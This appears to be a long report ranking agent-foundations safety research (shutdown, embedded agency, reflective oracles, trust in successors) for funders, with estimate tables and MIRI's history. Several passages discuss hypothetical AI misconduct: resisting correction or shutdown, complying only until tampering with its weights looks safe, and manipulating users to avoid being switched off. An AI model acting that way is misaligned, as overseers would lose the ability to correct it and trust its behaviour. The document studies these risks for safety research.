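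Reaching that limit would only show that a model judges arguments roughly as the experts do. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog suggests going further by having philosophers grade AI systems, which would then grade better systems, and so on. This could work because people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions, and expects it to get closer than humans even if it fails.

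He also describes a proposal by Carl Shulman to train several superintelligences with different ways of forming beliefs, see which does best on questions people can check, and trust that one on philosophy. He acknowledges that good reasoning about checkable questions may not carry over to philosophy. Decision theory is a hard case because the agents that score best in a game may owe their success to the population they play against.

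People would probably refuse to rely on an AI that was obviously bad at philosophy. A model that had become persuasive without becoming much wiser would be more dangerous, because its errors would look like progress. Philosophical competence is not always reassuring either. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that an AI might reasonably doubt that its real values match anyone else's. Someone who is very unsure about morality has a reason to gather generally useful resources until they know more, and an AI that reasoned this way could be hard to correct.

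### What to fund now

The general theory of logical counterfactuals does poorly on the criteria. A corrigible AI could probably take it over, few results would apply to trained networks, and extra people would add little to the chance of an answer within three years. A funder might still pay one person who is good at definitions to write a collection of small test cases, such as the two bills and the digit of pi, each with the answer any acceptable theory must give and the reason for it. Where experts disagree, the collection should include both arguments. AI agents could then search each proposed definition for spurious proofs.

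Researchers could now usefully apply compute to program equilibrium. One useful conjecture to develop would replace proofs with the estimates that researchers hope to get from a network's inner workings. Each of two programs would cooperate if it estimated a high enough chance that the other would. Researchers would then need to find out how accurate the estimates must be to prevent either program from exploiting the other.

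Experiments on trained models need a few machine-learning engineers, who should repeat the Kimi experiment in realistic settings with several agents, including tasks where one copy checks another's work, and test whether further training can reverse the change. Work on irrevocable commitments is more urgent than you would guess from its small literature, but it needs people who can write rules for deployed agents at least as much as it needs theorists. The first rules could cover what an agent may sign, lock or delegate without a human's approval.

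## Agents that are part of the world they model

To predict the results of its choices, an agent needs a model of the world that includes itself, its copies and its rivals. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known theory of an ideal agent in 2000. His agent, called AIXI, does not include itself in its model of the world.

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take in actions and produce percepts. Its prior is a version of Solomonoff's, with a weight of 2^−K for each hypothesis, where K is the length in bits of the hypothesis's shortest description. A description ten bits shorter therefore earns 1,024 times the weight. AIXI predicts by averaging over all its hypotheses ν₁, ν₂ and so on, using their current weights w:

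P(next percept) = w₁ × ν₁(next percept) + w₂ × ν₂(next percept) + …

AIXI updates the weights on its hypotheses by Bayes' rule and follows the plan with the highest expected reward. If the true environment is one of its hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth. No computer could run AIXI, but like Shannon's complete tree of chess moves, it gives practical programs something to approximate.

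### What goes wrong inside the world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is running their mind. In all of AIXI's hypotheses, its actions come from outside the environment. If somebody offered AIXI a reward of 10 to let them rewrite its program so that it works for them, it would therefore tend to accept. It can consider hypotheses in which its buttons stop working, but none in which it starts to press different buttons because its program has changed.

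AIXI also has no full model of a world that contains it. It considers only hypotheses whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, with estimates that only ever rise towards the right value. No program can do this for AIXI's own choices. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI, and in such a world its predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge.

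*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing hypotheses one at a time doesn't work. Suppose Alice's best policy isn't on Bob's list of policies she might follow. If he adds it, his beliefs change, and his own best policy may become one that isn't on Alice's list. If she then adds that one, her best policy may change too. They need lists that already include the best policies of agents who use those lists. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this problem in 1993 and called the condition a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive probability to what the others will actually do.

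Wyeth and Hutter tried a simpler repair, *joint AIXI*, which predicts its own actions with the same prior it uses for percepts. They tested it on a very easy world, where the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. For some sequences of actions, no matter how long this rule has held, joint AIXI will at some later step again give the correct reward a probability well below 1.

This proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never pick those actions itself, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice. The problem arises partly because its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, since some programs never output another symbol. If the agent rescales the probabilities to total 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken.

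### Oracles that can answer at random

The difficulty with two agents is clearest in matching pennies. Two programs that have access to each other's code each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the dodger wins it if they differ. If each program predicts the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. Computer scientists often study such problems by imagining an *oracle*, a device that can answer questions that no program can. An oracle that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop doesn't help here, because it can't in general predict a program that consults the same oracle.

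*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that can answer some questions at random. Each question asks whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program will output 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

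In matching pennies, let *q* be the probability that the dodger plays heads. The matcher wins with probability *q* if it plays heads and 1 − *q* if it plays tails. It writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2 = (q − (1 − q) + 1) / 2 = q

and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½. It plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The dodger does the same with its own values.

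| Dodger's chance of heads | Matcher plays | Dodger then plays | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ½ | Heads | Tails | No |
| Below ½ | Tails | Heads | No |
| Exactly ½ | Either, at random | Either, at random, if the matcher also plays heads half the time | Yes |

The only consistent answers make both programs play heads half the time. Neither program simulates the other, so they don't loop forever. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently, and that agents that use it play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

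Many games have several equilibria. Two oncoming drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and there is a reflective oracle for each convention. The theory doesn't determine which convention the drivers will follow, and two drivers with different oracles could crash.

Forecasters face a similar choice when their forecasts affect what happens. Suppose a bank will fail if a trusted forecaster predicts failure and survive if the forecaster predicts survival. Either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster decides the bank's fate by picking one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes an oracle that returns a set of values instead of a single one. The set is never empty, and it contains only one ordinary estimate when the answer doesn't affect the event.

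### A prior that includes agents of the same kind

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Their list contains every strategy that a program can carry out with random bits and one shared reflective oracle. Even if a program never finishes, the oracle assigns probabilities to its next move, so every program yields a complete strategy. Wyeth and colleagues then built a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy on the list, and proved that both the mixture and the best reply to it are also on the list. An agent that uses the mixture as its prior for its opponents therefore allows for opponents who reason as it does.

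Even a small weight is enough for learning. Suppose an opponent follows a strategy that involves no randomness, and the agent's prior gives that strategy a weight of 1/1,024. The probability the agent assigns to the opponent's whole sequence of moves then never falls below 1/1,024. Each time the agent gives the opponent's actual move a probability of 50% or less, the probability of the whole sequence falls by at least half. Ten halvings reduce it from 1 to 1/1,024, so this can happen at most ten times, however long they play.

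Players who know the rules of a repeated game end up playing almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. Ordinary Bayesian agents that don't know the rules, or even that other players exist, may decide that exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each such agent is playing a nearly optimal reply approaches 1.

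An earlier theorem by Foster and Young seemed to rule this out. A rational player chooses at random only if both options have exactly the same value, and a tiny random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the theorem because their list is too small to allow arbitrary changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the options tie exactly. The mathematics is sound, but real payoffs rarely meet its assumptions.

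Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has. The assumption that all players share one oracle is harder to accept, and Wyeth and colleagues say they can't see how to justify it in general. Sharing an oracle makes more sense for an agent predicting itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

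Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, go further and drop the boundary between agent and environment. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent learns about itself and the world together. It can then treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, which can lead copies to cooperate. They prove that such agents can have a grain of truth about one another while considering every computable universe. The proofs use reflective oracles and a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions and ignores programs that never finish.

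They also prove that these agents reach an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. This guarantee is weak because, in general environments, *any* set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium of this kind for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it will die if it opens a door will never open the door, and so will never learn otherwise. More exploration would correct such beliefs, but it is a risky way for an agent to learn what happens when it changes its own code.

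The newest result fixes the failure of joint AIXI. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the one before it and the odd bits can be anything. An ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule, but Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle always learns it.

The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid that copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits and applies the rule to the even ones. With a reflective oracle, the hybrid is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, so there is a limit to how much worse than the hybrid the predictor can do over the whole sequence. The two make identical forecasts for the odd bits, so the same limit holds for the even bits alone. If the limit is 100 bits of log loss, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability below 90% at most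 657 times.

Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give only a range for the next bit's probability. An agent could therefore learn how the world responds to its actions without being able to predict the actions. But the theorem is about prediction and doesn't specify what the agent should do.

### Parts with goals of their own

A part of an embedded agent could come to pursue a goal of its own. Preventing this is called *subsystem alignment*, one of the four problems into which Demski and Garrabrant divided embedded agency. None of the recent theorems is directly about it, though LessWrong lists a January 2026 post on conflict between subagents. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that parts of one mind might share a reflective oracle, in which case their convergence results would apply to the parts as players in a game.

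Those results would not make the parts work well together. Suppose two modules that share a processor are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 3 points if both use it sparingly and 1 if both hog it. If each module maximizes only its score in the current round, they will learn to predict each other almost perfectly and end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in treating an agent as a collection of changeable parts. In their most extreme model, from 2012, the agent is just some of the bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

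### Whether trained networks need the theory

Language models already act in the world that contains them. They edit files, run programs and help build their successors, and their developers did not need a theory of embedded agency to make this possible. An engineer could reasonably conclude that embedded agency is a problem only for idealised agents like AIXI.

Ordinary work rarely gives an agent a chance to change itself, so it reveals little about how the agent would treat such changes. Testers can create that chance, but the agent may realise it is being tested.

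Meulemans and colleagues' weak guarantee is a more general reason for caution, because agents that behave the same way can have very different beliefs about actions they have never tried. One agent may leave its weights alone because it accepts correction, and another because it expects to be caught, so the two will behave alike until tampering looks safe.

This is a good reason to want a theory of how agents treat their own modification, but existing work doesn't provide such a theory. Wyeth and Hutter admire the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, but they call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that can already compute whatever it needs has little reason to build a smarter successor.

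### Where support would help

Problems in embedded agency are now stated much more precisely than they were in 2014, and AI agents could start on several of them immediately. One is whether joint AIXI learns properly when it chooses its own actions. Another is whether an ordinary Solomonoff predictor, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1, can learn patterns that involve chance. Kusum settled this only for predictors with a reflective oracle. Work on such questions would need little compute, and researchers could write the definitions for several of them in Lean.

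The other criteria are less favourable. A corrigible AI could take over most of the general theory, and builders can't yet act on any of the theorems. Meulemans and colleagues point out that language-model agents also predict actions and observations in one sequence, which is the closest link to trained networks. Their paper has 13 authors and aims at better learning among many agents, so some of this work will probably continue without safety funding. Other parts are short of people, and in February 2025 Wyeth asked on LessWrong for somebody to take over one of his projects.

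If a funder can spare one person who is good at definitions, that person should work on agents that have limited computing power and can change their own code. A first experiment could put a small learning agent in a simulated world that also stores the agent's program, where some actions overwrite parts of that program. Researchers could then compare an agent that predicts its own future actions with one that assumes it will always choose as it does now, and see whether each protects its program, trades it away, or lets its makers correct it.

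## A worked ranking under three timelines

Researchers who have ranked AI safety work mostly put agent foundations in the lower half, though some of their reasons don't apply equally to all six problems. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas by how much they would help prevent an existential catastrophe. He gave agent foundations 3 out of 10, interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) 8, and work on learning people's preferences 1. Critch worried mainly about misuse, because a better theory of decisions could also help advertisers manipulate the public or help somebody build a dangerous agent. He expected theory aimed at real ethical problems to do much more good than theory in general.

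Critch still gave agent foundations the highest score for educational value, 8 out of 10, because it does the most to question faulty assumptions. He also argued that AI systems will perform some operations at least a million times. To be even 55% sure that a million of them all go well, you need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. He scored the field's neglect at 9 in 2015 and 8 in 2020, and predicted 7 for 2030, while he expected interpretability's score to fall from 8 to 2. Agent foundations may end up more neglected than he predicted, since he credited MIRI with about half of the world's progress in the field and MIRI has since turned to policy.

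O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas, and 53 of them rated the areas they knew from 1 to 5 on "importance" and "tractability". Importance measured how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. Tractability measured how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

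| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Decision theory | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |

The other 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. Even the top area's importance score comes from only three people. Ten people rated decision theory, and if one of them had scored it a point higher on both scales, it would have risen from 53rd to 49th. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year horizon counts against slow research. The experts answered between December 2024 and March 2025, before AI could prove hard theorems, so their tractability ratings are probably out of date for any problem that still needed a proof.

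Lists from 2026 don't rank their entries. Resolution wants to combine five areas: scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge), learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory, and the study of the personas that models adopt. It puts agent foundations under game theory. Resolution knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so it plans to pursue many at once. Levine used two AI models to choose the first problems for the Math for AI Safety hub, the public repository with eight research agendas. One wrote about 200 pages of problems overnight, and the other checked whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. This check removes bad problems but doesn't rank the rest.

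### Scores for the six problems

A funder can compare the six problems by asking what the same amount of work would achieve on each. Suppose one small team works for a year, starting now, and hand-over comes in three years. The table applies the value expression, with harm averted set to 1 for every problem. The scores are the products multiplied by 10,000, and they are useful only for comparing the problems.

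Every range is an estimate, marked E if it rests partly on published results and J if it rests on judgement alone. The gain is in percentage points. The middle score is the geometric mean of the low and high scores.

| Problem | Needed before hand-over | Gain from the work | Builders use it | Score: low to high | Middle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.4–0.9 J | 1–4 E | 0.2–0.45 E | 8–162 | 36 |
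| Ontological crises | 0.2–0.8 J | 0.25–1 E | 0.2–0.45 E | 1–36 | 6.0 |
| Trust in successors | 0.4–0.9 J | 0.14–1.4 J | 0.1–0.4 J | 0.6–50 | 5.3 |
| Logical uncertainty | 0.2–0.8 J | 0.2–0.8 E | 0.1–0.4 J | 0.4–26 | 3.2 |
| Decision theory | 0.05–0.2 J | 0.1–0.4 J | 0.05–0.2 J | 0.03–1.6 | 0.2 |
| Embedded agency | 0.05–0.2 J | 0.1–0.4 J | 0.025–0.1 J | 0.01–0.8 | 0.1 |

Only five of the 18 ranges rest on results, and none of the five is in the need column. For shutdown, the evidence comes from training language models with DReST, which took little extra training but only partly worked. For ontological crises, the evidence is that researchers have recovered planted secrets from models and that AI has helped prove theorems about shared concepts.

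The gain for logical uncertainty is based on the invented chances given earlier for the four parts of the Alignment Research Center's plan. Each percentage point added to the 20% chance of turning structure into advice raises the chance that the whole plan is ready by 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.19 points. If a year's work adds one to four points to the chance of turning structure into advice, the gain is about 0.2 to 0.8 points.

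For trust in successors, the high end of the range is the gain from the earlier timing example, in the case where AI can continue the work. That example probably assumed too much progress, so the low end is a tenth as large. The participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* who doubted general theorems about programs gave tiling as an example. Decision theory and embedded agency get low gains mainly because few of their questions lead to answers that builders could use. Dovetail Research warns in *Our research agenda* that its problems in agent foundations have no well-defined criteria for success, so a team could work for a year and still not agree on whether it had made progress.

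All but three pairs of ranges overlap. Shutdown scores higher than decision theory and embedded agency even if every estimate for shutdown is at its low end and every estimate for the other two is at its high end. In the same kind of comparison, ontological crises scores slightly higher than embedded agency, at 1 against 0.8.

### Hand-over in one, three and ten years

The date of hand-over mostly affects the gain. For shutdown, one year is barely enough to train larger models and test them on long tasks, while three years leaves time to improve the method as well. In ten years, other people would probably have done most of this anyway. With middle estimates for each factor, the full calculation is:

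1 year: 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.04) × 0.3 = 0.0018, a score of 18

3 years: 0.6 × (0.17 − 0.15) × 0.3 = 0.0036, a score of 36

10 years: 0.6 × (0.51 − 0.50) × 0.3 = 0.0018, a score of 18

A usable answer is much more likely with ten years than with three, but the team raises that chance by less. The next table repeats the calculation for all six problems, holding fixed the need for an answer and the chance that builders use it.

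| Problem | Gain, 1 year | Gain, 10 years | Score, 1 year | Score, 3 years | Score, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Ontological crises | 0.1–0.4 | 0.5–2 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 12 |
| Trust in successors | 0.1–1 | 0.4–4 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 15 |
| Logical uncertainty | 0.05–0.2 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Decision theory | 0.05–0.2 | 0.25–1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
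| Embedded agency | 0.05–0.2 | 0.25–1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Shutdown scores far higher than the other problems if hand-over comes within three years. With ten years, trust in successors and ontological crises nearly catch up, because a team has time to complete several steps that depend on each other. If a funder assigns probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% to hand-over in one, three and ten years, the average scores are 25 for shutdown, 6.7 for trust, 5.8 for ontological crises and 2.2 for logical uncertainty. Decision theory and embedded agency average about 0.2 and 0.1.

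### Three readers who disagree

People who disagree about AI will enter different numbers. A reader who thinks present training methods will suffice might see only a 5% chance that anybody needs a new answer on shutdown or ontological crises before hand-over. They would only halve the estimated need for work on trust and logical uncertainty, because a company would still have to find out whether its training worked. They would also halve the estimate for embedded agency. They would leave decision theory unchanged, since well-behaved agents from rival companies could still commit themselves to a conflict.

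Another reader trusts AI to finish any theory that people have stated properly. Levine's example supports this view. While checking a problem for the hub, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of a bounded version of Löb's theorem, one that covers proofs of limited length. The model proposed a repair, Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions, and Duclaux and colleagues have proved a version in Lean.

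This reader cuts the gain for shutdown and embedded agency to a quarter, since AI would soon do much of that work without the team. They double it for trust and decision theory, where the team would write the statements that AI needs. They leave it unchanged for ontological crises, which involve both kinds of work. The gain for logical uncertainty rises from 0.4 to 0.5 points because, if AI is certain to produce the estimators, each extra point on the chance for advice adds 0.24 points instead of 0.19.

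The last reader thinks nobody can check AI's help with conceptual work, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give about fuzzy tasks. This reader cuts the gain for trust, decision theory and embedded agency to a tenth, because people would have to finish that work alone. The reader halves the gain for ontological crises and logical uncertainty, where experiments on networks can catch some mistakes, and leaves the gain for shutdown unchanged, because researchers can count how often an agent resists.

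The middle scores for hand-over in three years are then:

| Problem | Original estimates | Present training suffices | AI finishes stated theory | AI's concepts can't be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 36 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 36 |
| Ontological crises | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Trust in successors | 5.3 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| Logical uncertainty | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Decision theory | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
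| Embedded agency | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Shutdown comes first or a close second for all three readers, and the general theories of decision and embedded agency come last. Trust in successors changes rank the most, from first for the reader who trusts AI to finish stated theory to fourth for the reader who thinks nobody can check AI's concepts. That reader may consider this problem the most important, but even if they were certain that people need an answer to it, its score would rise only from 0.5 to 0.9.

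With ten years until hand-over, trust scores well above shutdown for the first two readers. The scores are 7.6 and 1.5 for the reader who thinks present training suffices, and 30 and 4.5 for the reader who thinks AI can finish stated theory. For the reader who is sceptical about AI's concepts, trust scores 13 and shutdown 18, because ten years would give people some chance of finishing the work without AI.

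The reader who trusts present training might decide not to fund any of this work. Their six scores total about 8, compared with 51 for the original estimates, so safety work outside agent foundations could easily look better to them.

### How far to trust the scores

The factors are not independent. Suppose companies are equally likely to cooperate on safety or to race. If they cooperate, a year's work on shutdown adds three points to the chance of an answer, and builders have a 50% chance of using it. If they race, the work adds one point and builders have a 10% chance of using it. The averages are two points and 30%, the same as the middle estimates for shutdown. But most of the gain comes when companies cooperate, which is also when builders are more likely to use the answer. The chance of use should therefore be weighted by the gain, which makes it (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1) / 4, or 40%, and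 raises the score from 36 to 48.

The table also depends on several probabilities below 1%, which are easy to misjudge, so it helps to check how large an error would change the order. On the three-year timeline, trust would need a gain of three points to match shutdown, more than twice the top of its range. On the ten-year timeline, it would need 1.5 points, only slightly above its middle estimate of 1.3, so a funder who expects a long timeline should treat trust and shutdown as tied.

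The ranking also simplifies by assuming that every solution would avert equal harm. If agents that accept shutdown are so reckless that solving shutdown averts only a third as much harm as solving the other problems, its score falls to 12 with three years and 6 with ten. Shutdown would still rank first with three years, but with ten it would fall behind trust and ontological crises.

The scores also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. The decision theory row covers the general theory, but a funder could instead score the narrower problem of keeping deployed agents from making irrevocable commitments. That problem scores 4, using middle estimates of 0.4 for need, half a point for the gain and 0.2 for use. This is about twenty times the score for the general theory and slightly more than the score for logical uncertainty. Trust in successors already benefits from such narrowing,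 since its high score for need is mostly about when people should trust an AI.

Progress on one problem can change the value of working on another. Suppose companies adopt a reliable solution to the shutdown problem. A corrigible AI could then help people decide what their goals mean after a discovery in physics, so the chance that they need to solve ontological crises before hand-over might fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The score for that problem would then drop from 6 to 1.5. Work on trust in successors would keep most of its value, because an agent that accepts shutdown may still build one that doesn't.

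Progress on one problem can also make work on another more valuable. Resolution's example is debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other before a human judge. Game theorists might prove that the best strategies in a debate are safe, but the proof is useless if training never reaches those strategies, which is a question for learning theory. Levine describes a similar link between logical uncertainty and decision theory. A program that hasn't yet found a proof that its opponent will cooperate could use a logical inductor to estimate how likely cooperation is.

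To include such a link in the scores, suppose a good estimator for trained networks would add 20 percentage points to the chance of knowing when to trust a successor. A year's work on logical uncertainty adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of having the estimator, so its indirect value is 0.004 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 1 on the table's scale. That raises the score for logical uncertainty from 3.2 to 4.2.

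The effect is much larger if nobody can solve the trust problem without the estimator. The trust problem's score of 5.3 depends on a team being able to solve it separately. The score falls to 0.2 if the Alignment Research Center's whole plan, which has a 3.8% chance of success, has to succeed first. Before paying for work on trust, a funder should therefore ask which other results the proposed answer relies on and who is working on them.

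## Running a revived project and deciding when to stop

MIRI has already worked on all six problems, and its experience is the best available guide to what happens after a funder chooses one. Its staff recorded what they expected, what they thought they had achieved and why they gave up.

### What the first round achieved

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) lists MIRI's conceptual progress up to that year, including logical inductors, reflective oracles, functional decision theory, programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and early statements of the shutdown and tiling problems. Soares wanted these results to provide what he called *deconfusion*, the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a few years earlier MIRI's researchers couldn't write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and by 2018 they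 could. He didn't expect the results to tell anyone directly how to build a safe AI.

By that standard, the work went well. Demski, Wyeth and Kusum still build on logical inductors or reflective oracles. One employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" in the discussion of a fundraising post by MIRI (2025). But the work had little effect on real systems. Soares acknowledged that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, and said they weren't supposed to.

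MIRI also forecast its own progress in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), using a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress) based mainly on the most important result of the year.

| Area | Predicted for 2015, 2016, 2017 | Scored afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning by an agent inside its world | 3, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
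| Trust in smarter successors | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Specifying human values | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

Corrigibility did badly, although shutdown now looks like the best of the six problems to fund, partly because researchers now have a proposal they can test by training agents. MIRI later merged most of the last three areas into one category, where unexpected progress on successors hid the disappointments elsewhere and made its 2016 forecasts look better than they were. A funder should therefore ask for forecasts about narrow questions. The researchers also scored their own work, so a team could have given itself a 5 every year without producing anything that others used.

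MIRI's engineering-heavy research ended in 2020 without a clear lesson. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares was unsure whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI had kept most of the work private, so outsiders couldn't easily tell either. Soares argued that alignment researchers have a deadline and should drop work that is going too slowly to meet it.

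He and Yudkowsky later became pessimistic about agent foundations for the same reason. MIRI (2024) announced that it would part ways with its agent foundations team at the end of June. Their objection is weaker now for problems that only need a proof.

### How such projects fail

A formal problem can lose its connection to real systems. Each simplification makes the mathematics easier, but after several, the theorem may be about an agent that nobody will ever build. Work on tiling had this problem when it assumed agents that act only on proofs. An early sign is that the team can't name any assumption of its latest theorem that it has measured in a trained network.

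Proofs can also pile up while nobody examines the definitions. Mathematicians' habits make this more likely. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a professional rule that definitions are worth "zero points" and the best jobs should go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. A team with AI agents can produce theorems in bulk and feel productive. If it has kept adding theorems for three months without changing or rejecting a definition, it probably isn't checking whether the definitions are right.

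The work may help companies make AI more capable. Soares thought it very hard to predict whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error at each step of a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make the calculation faster, so publishing a result like it wouldn't speed up AI. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. The difficulty of predicting this was one reason MIRI began to keep most of its research private by default.

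Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to hire, raise money and get useful criticism. He also noted that the danger of publishing is smaller if AI is close, because a new theory then has less time to influence how companies build it. With hand-over perhaps one to three years away, publishing seems the better default. Resolution plans to check whether a result could be misused, then publish quickly. A team should also watch who first uses its results. If an estimator designed to find rare catastrophes mainly helps companies train models more cheaply, the team should stop publishing improvements to it.

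People who build AI may never read the work. According to Resolution, no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, disagreed with its turn towards policy and public communication. In a note to MIRI's January 2024 announcement, she argued for technical research aimed at government advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. Choosing such readers in advance makes failure easier to notice. If none of them has asked a question or disputed an assumption after six months, they probably aren't reading the work.

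### From a problem to a tested theorem

One gap in Neutrality is that an assistant may influence its own shutdown by influencing its users. A team that takes up this gap should start by writing a two- or three-page problem statement that a mathematician from another field could work from. The statement should include the definitions, the smallest unsolved case, what would count as an answer, and which decision about training depends on the answer.

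The statement also needs examples that any acceptable definition must classify correctly. An assistant that people keep running because it writes good reports has done nothing wrong, but one they keep running because it flatters them has. It is harder to classify an assistant that truthfully warns a hospital that switching it off now would corrupt patients' records. The team should decide how to classify such cases before trying to prove anything.

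The team should keep a list of failed approaches and the case where each one failed. An entry can be one sentence, such as "A compensating reward makes the agent indifferent to shutdown, but it then won't spend resources to repair the wire from the button." A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thought people underestimate partial results and need a way to verify and document them, so that others don't repeat the work. Successes can also be hard for others to use if they aren't written up. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

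Next, the team can list every claim in its safety argument and how it will check each one. Lean can check whether, in a simple model, an agent that meets the definition would ever gain by flattering its users. Experiments can measure how often a trained assistant violates the definition on a set of tasks. Whether the definition captures what people mean by manipulation is a matter of judgement. One named person should be responsible for that judgement and review it whenever the definition changes.

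AI agents can then work on the proofs, while academics take subproblems that interest them for their own sake. Resolution says that research on heuristic arguments has been producing conjectures in complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires) that specialists elsewhere may be able to settle. The Alignment Research Center has suggested that different academics extend its estimators to different kinds of program.

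Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, doubts that anyone can point newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. In his experience, people don't seem inclined to leave a hard question open for years or to treat their basic concepts as provisional, though he says he may be deluded. Another participant in the same discussion thread asked whether turning alignment into small, attractive problems had ever drawn in people who later did useful work, and got no clear answer.

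The best evidence that outsiders can make progress on small problems comes from natural latents, where other people greatly improved the constant in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. But they didn't have to choose the definitions, so Benson-Tilsen could still be right about that harder part. Small problems may be most useful for finding the few people who can both prove results and choose definitions. If somebody solves a problem and then explains why it was the wrong question, the team should try to hire them.

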